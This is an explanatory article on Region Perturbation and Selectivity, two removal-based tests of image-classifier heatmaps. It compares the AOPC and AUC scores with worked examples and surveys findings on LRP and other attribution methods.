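# Region Perturbation and Selectivity: testing image explanations by removing regions

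## Heatmaps, faithfulness and the pixel-flipping test

Region Perturbation and Selectivity are two tests for explanations of image classifiers. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and scores each class on a fixed list. An explanation of its decision is often a heatmap, which gives each pixel of the image a score for its importance to the classifier's output. To check a heatmap, both tests remove regions of the image one after another, starting with the region that the heatmap ranks highest, and record how far the classifier's output falls. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced Region Perturbation, and Montavon, Samek and Müller introduced Selectivity in 2017. Both extend pixel flipping, a slightly older test that works on single pixels.

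### What an image classifier puts out

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of filter layers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe a typical one in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs one number per class. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

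The last layer first produces a raw score for each class, the logit, which can take any value. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If S_c is the logit of class c, its softmax probability is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all classes, so that the probabilities add up to one.

A test that measures how far the output falls must use either the logit or the softmax probability, and the two can change differently. Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The softmax probability of "dog" is about 0.88. If painting over the cat lowers the "cat" logit to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.99. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits to generate images that maximise a class, because lowering the other classes' scores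 is enough to raise a probability.

The choice also changes the heatmap. In their review of the field, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) explain the class "passenger car" for a photograph that also shows a locomotive. Both vehicles contribute positively to the logit. When the explanation instead targets the odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive contributes negatively.

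### Five ways to compute a heatmap

An attribution method computes a heatmap from an image and a classifier. Five such methods appear repeatedly in the experiments with removal tests.

Gradient sensitivity, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to deep networks, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and keeps the largest magnitude over the three colour channels. A high score means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. Samek and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that this is different from the pixel supporting the class. The deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus runs the network's operations backwards from an activation to the pixels, using transposed versions of the same filters. It sets negative signals to zero along the way, which removes evidence against the class.

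*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. In its exact form, the pixel scores add up to the output score, with positive scores for evidence in favour of the class and negative scores for evidence against it.

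*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents Integrated Gradients, which also fixes the sum of the scores. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline, usually a black image for photographs, to the real image and accumulates the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the result by the difference between image and baseline, giving scores that sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser scale. It uses the gradient of the logit to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, adds them up and keeps the positive part. For the common VGG network, this produces a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which must be enlarged to the size of the image.

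### Why a convincing heatmap can be wrong

These methods often disagree about the same image, and there is no reference heatmap to check them against, because making one would require an expert who already understood how the network decides. Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model used. Checking whether the highlighted pixels make sense to a person does not measure this.

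*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a heatmap can look plausible without reflecting what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the heatmap each time. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, did not change even after all the learned weights had been replaced. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the old and new signed rankings fell to zero almost at once. A test that uses only the ranking of the pixels would therefore have removed them in a different order, even though an observer would still have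 seen the same bird.

The conclusions about particular methods are less certain than the general warning. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight-randomisation check depends on the data and the task. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on tasks designed to control for this. The paper does not dispute that a heatmap used to explain or debug a model should depend on that model.

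People can also reject a heatmap that is right. Bach and colleagues found that LRP gave high scores to the road surface under a tabby cat, where the colour and texture resembled the fur. For a handwritten 3, the blank area on the left counts as evidence, because a stroke there would make the digit an 8. Someone who compared either heatmap with the object's outline would rate it lower for including these areas.

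A more direct check is to change the image and see what the network does. Zeiler and Fergus had already moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the output at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". They used the square to find important areas, while pixel flipping changes the image in a similar way to check an existing heatmap.

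### Pixel flipping on handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues built their test on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits in which almost every pixel is close to black or white. They scaled the values so that white is −1 and black is 1, so flipping a pixel means multiplying its value by −1. The classifier was a network with three hidden layers that reached 99.2% accuracy.

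The pixel-flipping test starts with an LRP heatmap for one digit and one class, and sorts the 784 pixels by score. It flips the highest-scoring pixels first, runs the network on the altered image and records the output, then continues down the list. In the worked examples, each step flips 1% of the pixels, about eight, and the run stops when the predicted class changes. For the main results, Bach and colleagues averaged the outputs over about a thousand 3s and a thousand 4s, and then over all ten digits.

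The outputs, plotted against the number of flipped pixels, form a perturbation curve. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) defines this curve as the sequence f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x_d), where x_k is the image after the k most relevant of its d pixels have changed. A smaller area under the curve means that the output fell earlier and that the heatmap was better at finding the pixels that matter.

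A steep fall in the output alone would prove little, since flipping enough pixels in any order ruins a digit. Bach and colleagues therefore also flipped the pixels in a different order, starting with those whose scores were closest to zero. The output for the true class then declined very slowly, whereas flipping the highest-scoring pixels first brought it down fast and eventually changed the prediction. This contrast is evidence that the heatmap separated pixels the network depends on from pixels that hardly affect it.

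Two further runs tested details of the heatmaps that a person might doubt. The first flipped only high-scoring pixels outside the pen strokes. The output still fell quickly and the 3s turned into 8s, so the blank area was part of the evidence. The second used the heatmap of a 3 for the wrong class, "8", and flipped the most negative pixels. Removing this evidence against "8" led the network to classify the digit as an 8 over part of the range. The same method worked less well for turning 4s into 9s. The altered digits looked like a noisy blob on a stick, and the output for "9" rose only moderately.

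Bach and colleagues called the analysis semi-quantitative and conceded that digits mildly favour their method, since networks learn them well and probably rely on much the same shapes as people. The flip itself is also ambiguous, because turning a white pixel black both removes the information that the spot was empty and adds ink. When a 3 becomes an 8, the output for "3" falls partly from lost evidence and partly from new evidence for "8", and the curve does not separate the two. This is hard to avoid with two-valued pixels, which can only be changed to one other value.

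### Why photographs need a different procedure

A colour pixel has no opposite state, because it holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, each usually with 256 levels. Centring the values on zero and multiplying by −1 produces a photographic negative, which leaves mid-grey pixels unchanged. Covering an area with a fixed colour has a similar weakness. Bach and colleagues remarked that a grey box may hide a flower but will not effectively hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

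Changing a single pixel also has little effect on how a network classifies a large image. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used an evolutionary search for one pixel, and a new colour for it, that would change the predicted class. They succeeded on 16.04% of ImageNet test images. If a deliberate search fails on about five images in six, changing the top pixel of a heatmap to an arbitrary value will seldom do much. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), which computes heatmaps by removing parts of the input, removes patches of connected pixels because removing only one is expected to have little effect. An earlier version of that work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), reported the surprising result that removing one pixel does have some effect. But the effect was largest at pixels where the network is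 especially sensitive, and larger patches gave a better picture of which parts of an image are evidence for or against a class.

Flipping many single pixels lowers the output, but possibly for the wrong reason. Networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that change the output drastically but that a person can barely see. For example, when Samek and colleagues ran pixel flipping on ImageNet photographs with several attribution methods for their 2020 review, Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall. After 10% of the pixels had been flipped, a picture of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog had lost most of its score, though the dog was still plainly visible. The curve then levelled off. By contrast, the curves for LRP and for a method that covers patches fell steadily until the evidence for the class had gone.

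That early fall shows that the network reacts strongly to the pixels Integrated Gradients ranks highest, so in one sense the ranking is accurate. But it poorly explains why the network answered "dog", because the dog's features are mostly still in the image. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a related objection to all removal tests, that the score may drop merely because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data.

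A random order can score better than a heatmap in a removal test. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports such a test on 200 photographs of diseased crop leaves. The area under the curve was 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM and 0.225 for a random control, so the random order destroyed the prediction faster. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame. The evidence is spread across the leaf, so cutting out a compact area leaves plenty of informative texture behind. If so, the comparison depends on the spatial pattern of the removals as well as on the quality of the heatmap.

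The last obstacle is the amount of computation. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, compared with 784 in a digit image, and flipping them one by one takes one network run per pixel. A test set of 1,000 images would need about 50 million runs for each attribution method. Removing pixels in groups solves this. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) changes 112 pixels per step, so an image of this size takes 448 steps. However, the pixels are grouped by rank and can lie anywhere in the image, so the removed pixels are still scattered.

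### What a removal test has to fix

For photographs, the name "pixel flipping" no longer fully specifies the procedure, because the tester must also decide which pixels to remove together in each step. Removing a region of neighbouring pixels takes out a recognisable piece of content, but it makes the ranking coarser and requires a rule for combining many pixel scores into one.

Each removed region also needs a replacement. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses the mean of the image. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean and blurred replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026) mainly uses the mean colour but repeats the evaluation with blur, on the grounds that results depend on the replacement.

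The heatmap determines the order of removal, but tests differ in how they handle negative scores. Bach and colleagues remove the highest positive scores first, which leaves evidence against the class until the end. *MambaLIFT* ranks by absolute size, so strong evidence against the class is removed along with strong evidence for it, and removing the evidence against it can raise the output. *Hidden Monotonicity* keeps the signs. The same heatmap can therefore produce different curves in two tests that are both called pixel flipping. Some tests, including *MambaLIFT* and *Learn to Rank*, also remove the lowest-scoring pixels first to check whether they are dispensable.

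Finally, a test must define what the curve measures and, usually, how to summarise it in a single number. *Hidden Monotonicity* plots the logit of the class, while *Learn to Rank* plots the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. *MambaLIFT* scores a heatmap by the difference between the areas under the curves for the two removal orders. Region Perturbation replaces square patches with random colours, starting from the top of the ranking, and bases its score on the average fall in output.

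## Region Perturbation: the procedure and its first results

Samek and colleagues defined Region Perturbation in 2015 as a general procedure in which the tester chooses the regions and what replaces them. Using one set of choices, they compared three attribution methods on about 15,000 photographs and found that LRP performed best. Later comparisons only partly support that result. Researchers still use the definition, and they now also apply the score introduced with it to language models.

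### The ordered list and the removal step

The procedure starts from an image x and a function f that scores the class the heatmap explains. Samek and colleagues require only that f is never negative and indicates how certain it is that an object of that class is present. A softmax probability meets these requirements, but a logit does so only if it is never negative.

The heatmap then supplies an ordered list of locations,

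O = (r₁, r₂, …, r_L).

A location is a position in the image, such as the row and column of a point on a grid. The heatmap gives each location r a score H(x, f, r), and the list runs from the highest score to the lowest, so r_i comes before r_j exactly when H(x, f, r_i) > H(x, f, r_j). The test uses only this order, so two heatmaps that rank the locations in the same way get the same result, even if one concentrates nearly all its relevance on a single spot and the other spreads it almost evenly. A tester can also make the list without a heatmap, for example by shuffling the locations to get a random order for comparison.

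Removal follows the list:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x,

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k) for k = 1, 2, …, L.

The function g takes an image and a location and returns the same image without the information at that location. Each step applies g to the output of the previous step, so x⁽³⁾ has lost the information at r₁, r₂ and r₃. The order of removal stays fixed because the scores come from the heatmap of the intact image. Samek and colleagues call this process "most relevant first", or MoRF.

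Pixel flipping is the special case in which every location is a single pixel and g switches that pixel to its opposite state. In general, g may act on a whole neighbourhood of r_k, and may fill it with random values or blur it.

### The area over the perturbation curve

To compare heatmaps, Samek and colleagues condense the perturbation curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve or AOPC:

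AOPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the test set. Each term of the sum is the total fall in output after k steps, and AOPC is the average of these falls. A higher value means the output fell further or earlier.

Suppose that a network gives an intact image a score of 0.9, and that removing three regions one at a time lowers the score to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3. The falls from the original score are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so AOPC is 1.4/4 = 0.35. Another heatmap ranks the same regions in the opposite order, and the scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The falls are then 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and AOPC is about 0.23. Both runs end with the same regions missing and the same score, but the first has a higher AOPC because its heatmap ranked the most important region first.

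Since f is never negative, the output cannot fall by more than f(x⁽⁰⁾), so a network that gives its predicted classes an average score of 0.4 cannot reach an AOPC above 0.4, however good the heatmaps are. AOPC can be negative if removing regions raises the output. It also depends on L, because a longer run usually adds larger falls to the average. Two AOPC values are therefore comparable only if the runs had the same number of steps and removed the same amount per step.

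The formula also has more than one version. The term for k = 0 is always zero but still counts in the divisor. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024), which applies the score to language models by masking words, leaves this term out and divides by the number of steps. This version would give the first heatmap in the example 0.47 instead of 0.35. With 100 steps, the two versions differ by only 1%. Selectivity uses the area under the curve instead.

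### Photographs with patches of noise

Samek and colleagues used two networks that other researchers had trained, without changing them. One came with the software library Caffe and was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The other was trained on about 2.4 million photographs from MIT Places, a collection of scenes in 205 categories. Both have the same design, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

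The test used 5,040 images from each of three collections. The ImageNet network classified images from ILSVRC2012, the 2012 edition of the ImageNet competition. The Places network classified test images from MIT Places and images from SUN397, a different collection of scenes. The researchers used only SUN397 images whose category also exists in MIT Places. They computed every heatmap for the class the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was right, so the test needed no labels.

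Samek and colleagues compared gradient sensitivity, deconvolution and LRP with a random order. They tested gradient sensitivity and deconvolution in two versions each, which differ in how they combine the three colour channels into one score per pixel. They tested LRP in three versions. Two use the ε-rule, which adds a constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, with ε set to 0.01 or 100. The third uses the αβ-rule, which passes positive and negative contributions back separately. They took the settings from the original LRP paper without tuning them.

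In this experiment, g replaced each square of 9 by 9 pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. The squares did not overlap, and each covered 0.157% of the image. A run removed the first 100 squares on the list, or 15.7% of the image. The researchers repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They used 5,040 images to balance a representative sample against computing time. For one ranking method and one test set, this meant about five million altered images. Two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

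They chose noise because they considered a region highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the class score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. In the 2017 journal version, Samek and colleagues added that uniform noise needs no model of what images look like. A replacement that estimates plausible content would bring its model's assumptions into the test.

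They also chose noise to see how the classifier behaves on images unlike natural photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues object to removal tests because removal produces such images. The comparison with a random order partly addresses their objection, since both orders add the same amount of noise, though in different patterns. In principle the noise could take many forms, but a square of 81 independently drawn pixels almost always looks like television static rather than grass or sky, so the experiment tested one kind of strange content many times.

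Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 steps because they cared about how heatmaps rank the most important regions, not the order among regions that hardly matter. They also wanted to limit computing time, since covering a whole image with squares of 9 by 9 pixels would take more than 600 steps. They chose this size partly so that 100 steps would change a significant part of the image, and partly because it roughly matches the size of the two networks' filters.

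If the procedure stops early, only the beginning of the curve counts. This can favour a method whose curve drops steeply and then levels off, as the curve for Integrated Gradients did in the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues.

### LRP first, gradient sensitivity last

Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC relative to the random order against the number of steps. LRP had the highest values on all three test sets, with the ε-rule slightly ahead of the αβ-rule. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random order. Gradient sensitivity came last. It was better than the random order on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but worse on SUN397.

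The same pattern appeared when they ran the networks in training mode instead of their normal mode, with dropout switching off randomly chosen neurons.

The SUN397 result needs an explanation, because a heatmap that carries no information should do about as well as a random order. The same network classified SUN397 and MIT Places, but it was trained only on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues argue that SUN397 photographs lie outside the range of images that the function f was trained on. A gradient describes how f changes near one image, and in parts of the image space that training did not cover, these changes may have little to do with the class. They expect LRP and deconvolution to suffer less because these methods take into account the features of the whole object or scene. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of test sets that may also differ in other ways, and the researchers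 did not test it separately.

They had a more general reason to expect gradient sensitivity to do badly. A gradient measures the effect of small changes in a particular direction, and random noise almost never changes the image in that direction. The journal version illustrates the difference between sensitivity and support for the class with a photograph of a scooter on an empty street. The street can get a high gradient score because painting motorbike-like shapes onto it would raise the score for "scooter". But the empty street itself gives that class little support, so replacing it with noise may change little. Gradient sensitivity therefore came last partly because it measures something other than support.

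The scores also depended on the test set. AOPC was highest on ILSVRC2012, where the methods also beat the random order by a wider margin. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's images, which mostly show objects against a less important background. A cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so a random square is also likely to contain some. A low AOPC on such images does not by itself mean that the heatmap is poor.

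### What changed in the journal version

The 2017 version kept the definition, the formula and the main results. Its most important addition was an appendix in which Samek and colleagues repeated the experiment with regions of 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and 19×19 pixels. LRP's ε-rule ranked first at every size. An intermediate setting of ε = 1, which the main experiment had not included, did better than much larger or smaller values.

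Second place depended on the size of the region. Deconvolution beat gradient sensitivity only with regions of 9 by 9 and 19 by 19 pixels. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks' filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution heatmaps contain many patterns that resemble the filters. Replacing a region about as large as a filter destroys such a pattern completely and lowers the output, whereas changing a single pixel barely affects the filter's response. LRP heatmaps, by contrast, often trace the outline of the object, so even small regions of noise along the outline damage its shape.

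Changing the region size also changes how much of the image a run destroys. One hundred single pixels are about 0.2% of the image, while 100 squares of 19 by 19 pixels are about 70%. The appendix therefore does not show whether deconvolution gained from the larger regions or from the added noise. To save computing time, Samek and colleagues also left out the random order and measured everything relative to gradient sensitivity. The appendix thus ranks the methods at each size but does not show whether they beat a random order.

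### File size and network accuracy

Samek and colleagues also wanted heatmaps to be simple, highlighting the relevant parts of an image and nothing else. As a rough measure of simplicity, they saved the heatmaps as image files. Noise compresses badly, so a noisy heatmap produces a larger file. The 2015 paper gives these average sizes in kilobytes:

| Test set | Format | Gradient sensitivity | Deconvolution | LRP |
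|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The order is the same as in the removal test, and a measure of image entropy also rated the LRP heatmaps as the simplest. The journal version drops the averages but keeps plots that compare the files image by image. These simplicity results are weak support for the ranking, because simplicity and faithfulness are different properties. A blank heatmap, for example, would give the smallest file. Samek and colleagues therefore treat complexity only as an auxiliary criterion.

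In a last, brief experiment, Samek and colleagues tested whether AOPC could help to judge networks, not only heatmaps. They computed one network's accuracy and AOPC at different stages of its training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and found that the two were correlated. They suggest that a well-trained network picks up the relevant structures in an image, while a poorly trained one relies on overall image statistics and so produces less meaningful heatmaps. If so, AOPC could indicate how good a network is without labelled test images, at least among networks of the same design. They left a thorough study of the link to later research.

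The correlation may have a simpler cause. A network's output for its predicted class usually grows during training, and AOPC cannot exceed that output. AOPC can therefore rise even if the heatmaps rank the regions no better than before.

Edin and colleagues showed how much AOPC can depend on the model. In one example, they compare two linear models with four inputs each. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When all inputs are 1, both models output 1, and each input's exact contribution equals its weight. Removing the inputs from largest to smallest contribution gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, using the version of the formula that omits the zero term. Both explanations are perfect, and the second model scores higher only because it depends mostly on one input.

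The same happens in trained networks. On one set of texts, Edin and colleagues found that the highest AOPC any removal order could reach averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order, so they did this only for texts of up to 12 words and used an approximate search for longer ones. Their experiments did not include images, but the linear example applies to any kind of input. This is a reason to be cautious about the CIFAR-10 result, since a network may come to rely on fewer or more parts of the image as it learns.

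### LRP in later comparisons

All five people who wrote the 2015 paper had also worked on the LRP paper of the same year, and they addressed the suspicion that their test might favour their own method. They argued that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification. It does not use LRP's principle that pixel scores should add up to the output.

Samek and colleagues even thought that the two networks in the experiment put LRP at a slight disadvantage. LRP explains how far the output is from zero, and its designers had in mind classifiers for which zero means complete uncertainty. These networks had learned only to give the correct class the highest score, so complete uncertainty would correspond to some positive value. They could have retrained the networks, but they preferred to test LRP on other people's classifiers as they were.

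This argument is convincing about the test's formula, but it doesn't address the choice of competing methods. One of the two, gradient sensitivity, measures something different, and the experiment predates Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, so the 2015 ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a much larger comparison from outside the group, reached a different result. It ranked 17 methods on ImageNet photographs, retina scans and aerial images, using two convolutional networks and a transformer, a newer type of network built around a mechanism called attention. On Region Perturbation with uniform noise, the plain gradient came 14th and LRP 15th. A method that combines LRP with the transformer's attention weights came first. Klein and colleagues note that their results contradict earlier findings of high faithfulness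 for LRP. But LRP came first on all three of their measures of simplicity, so the agreement found in 2015 between small files and high AOPC does not hold in general.

Klein and colleagues' version of the test differs from the original. They removed only 10 or 20 squares, of 14 by 14 or 18 by 18 pixels, and scored 50 images per collection. They also discarded all negative scores, which Samek and colleagues had considered one of LRP's advantages. On the transformer they had to use a different LRP rule, which they believe harmed LRP's results. The transformer doesn't fully explain LRP's poor results, though, because LRP still tied with the plain gradient near the bottom when they averaged the ranks from their faithfulness tests on the convolutional networks alone.

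They also found that Region Perturbation can favour a method that works similarly to the test. Occlusion, the moving-square method of Zeiler and Fergus, came third on Region Perturbation but 16th on pixel flipping. LRP does not resemble the test in this way, which supports the original argument that the test does not favour LRP.

LRP does better in other comparisons. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports a patch-removal test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. LRP and a sampling method based on Shapley values, which average a pixel's contribution over many combinations of other pixels, outperformed Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input. All four clearly beat a random order. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), from the Berlin institutions where much of the work on LRP took place, used Selectivity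 on 565 ImageNet photographs and a transformer. An LRP variant had the best score, 4.45, and the plain gradient had the worst, 6.03 (lower is better). In pixel flipping, LRP variants also came first on the transformer and on two convolutional networks.

These studies chose the settings of LRP in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. Samek and colleagues had already found that the ε-rule did much better with ε = 100 than with ε = 0.01. Klein and colleagues adjusted each method by looking at its heatmaps for five images per collection. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a systematic search over settings on separate images, for both LRP and its competitors. In *Disentangled Explanations*, the setting for one of the three networks came from a search that used the removal score itself, which gives methods with adjustable settings an advantage over those without.

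## Selectivity and how its score relates to AOPC

Selectivity scores a heatmap by the area under its perturbation curve (AUC), while Region Perturbation uses the average fall in output (AOPC). An early fall makes the AUC low and the AOPC high. If both tests use the same regions, replacement, model output and number of steps, they rank heatmaps the same way, apart from small differences due to the formula used for the area. Published tests seldom share all of these settings, and the stopping point and choice of output can change which heatmap scores best.

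### A property and a procedure

The name "selectivity" comes from the tutorial *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), which describes two properties that a good explanation should have, whatever method produced it. The first is continuity, which means that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations. The second is selectivity, which means that an explanation should give relevance to the variables with the strongest impact on the output f(x).

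The tutorial then gives a procedure for measuring selectivity. The tester sorts the features from most to least relevant and works down the list:

1. Record the current output f(x).
2. Remove the most relevant feature that is still present.
3. Repeat until no features are left.

The recorded outputs form a perturbation curve, and the score is the area under it. A feature can be a pixel, a patch, or a word in a text. The tester removes a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero.

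Montavon and colleagues credited this test to the 2015 papers on LRP and Region Perturbation and called it "pixel-flipping", although their example removes patches. Others have since used "Selectivity" as the name of the procedure. The software library Quantus lists it under that name, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies it to tables, replacing the entries of a row one by one as if they were pixels.

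A heatmap can score well on the procedure without clearly having the property, because the property leaves "impact" undefined. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle from either of its two wheels, so the output falls only when both are removed. Removing one wheel has no impact, so a heatmap based on single removals would give both wheels a score of zero. But a heatmap that ranks the wheels first and second scores well on the procedure, because the output falls sharply at the second step. AUC measures the cumulative effect of removing features in one particular order.

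In a preprint of the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues told the tester to find the feature with the highest relevance for x, remove it from x and repeat. Since x changes at every step, this could mean computing a new heatmap after each removal. In the journal version, the tester sorts the features once, before the first removal, as in Region Perturbation. A test that recomputes the heatmap mostly evaluates explanations of damaged images and needs one heatmap per step instead of one per image.

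### The test on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a convolutional network trained on the MNIST digits. They divided each 28-by-28 image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and, at each step, set the most relevant remaining patch to black. They used patches so that each step would remove actual content without the artefacts that come from changing single pixels. They then averaged the curves over many digits.

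LRP and guided backpropagation were more selective than two simpler methods, sensitivity analysis (which squares the gradient at each pixel) and simple Taylor decomposition (which here multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value). LRP with the αβ-rule scored best. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to how it handles negative evidence, which stays in the image until the end and keeps lowering the output.

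That may explain why this version of LRP performed best, but it cannot explain the whole ranking. Simple Taylor decomposition also produces negative scores, and it did worse than guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals.

The procedure records the output before each removal, so with 49 patches it records 49 values, from the intact digit to an image with one patch left. It never records the output for the completely black image. The pixel-flipping curve of Maess and colleagues instead starts after the first removal and ends with the image in which every pixel has changed. For a long curve, one value more or less at either end hardly affects the score.

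### Why the two scores agree

Let f₀ be the output for the intact image and f_k the output after k removals. For one image, the definition of AOPC gives

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} (f₀ − f_k) = f₀ − m,

where

m = 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} f_k.

Each of the sum's L+1 terms contains f₀ once, so dividing by L+1 makes these contributions average to f₀. AOPC is therefore the starting output, f₀, minus m, the mean height of the perturbation curve.

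The starting output depends on the image, the class and the network, but not on the heatmap. If heatmap A's AOPC is 0.1 higher than heatmap B's, its curve is therefore 0.1 lower on average. The same holds for averages over a test set, as long as every attribution method explains the same classes on the same images. If the replacement is random noise, the two tests must also use the same random values, or repeat the removal often enough for chance differences to average out.

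AUC is the mean height m multiplied by the width of the plot. Adding up the recorded outputs instead gives (L+1)·m. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) add up the softmax probabilities from the intact to the fully covered image and divide by the number of regions, which gives almost exactly the mean height. Neither convention changes the order of the heatmaps, because each multiplies all their mean heights by the same factor.

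The conventions make published values hard to compare. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics*, Selectivity lies between 0 and 1. The Selectivity scores of 4.45 and 6.03 in *Playing the Network Backward* cannot be averages of probabilities, so that study must have used a different output or a different width. The direction of the score is also easy to confuse. When the most influential features are removed first, a higher area is better according to the formula in Blücher and colleagues, but a lower area is better according to their diagram. The diagram is right, since they say a steep descent indicates a faithful heatmap.

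A small disagreement can arise if the tester joins the recorded points with straight lines and measures the area under them. This trapezoidal rule counts the first and last points only half:

area = Σ_{k=0}^{L} f_k − (f₀ + f_L)/2.

The starting output is the same for all heatmaps, so only the last point can make AUC and AOPC rank them differently. Suppose heatmap C gives the outputs 1.00, 0.60 and 0.30, and heatmap D gives 1.00, 0.50 and 0.42. C has the lower mean height, 0.633 against 0.640, and so the higher AOPC. But D has the better AUC, because its trapezoidal area is smaller, 1.21 against 1.25. The last point has less influence as the number of steps grows. It has no effect on the ranking if the run ends with the whole image replaced by fixed content, because the last point is then the same for every heatmap.

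### How the stopping point can change the winner

The first Region Perturbation experiments stopped after removing 100 squares, while Selectivity removes every region. This difference can reverse a result even if the formulas agree perfectly. The next table compares two heatmaps, A and B, on an image with six regions. The AOPC columns show the score each heatmap would get if the test stopped at that row.

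| Regions removed | Output for A | Output for B | AOPC for A | AOPC for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.403 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.436 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.460 | 0.575 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.530 | 0.629 |

After two removals, A has the better AOPC, 0.35 against 0.27. Over the whole image, the mean heights are 0.47 for A and 0.37 for B, so B is better on both AUC and AOPC. B's output is already lower at the third removal, but its average only becomes better than A's at the fourth, because the average still includes A's early advantage. Leaving out the last row, as in the tutorial, would not change which one scores better.

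Heatmap A is better for finding a single region whose removal has a large effect. But its ranking of the whole image has a serious fault, because the region it ranked last was enough to keep the output at 0.42 after the other five were removed. The early score could not reflect this because the test ended before reaching that region.

This does not matter to a tester who, like Samek and colleagues, cares only about the order of the most relevant regions. The last images in a full run are also the strangest, so the network's output for them may mean little. Others run the test to the end. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, replaced every pixel, one at a time, which takes 50,176 steps for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. *MambaLRP* (2024) covers the same range in ten steps, setting another tenth of the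 pixels to zero at each step.

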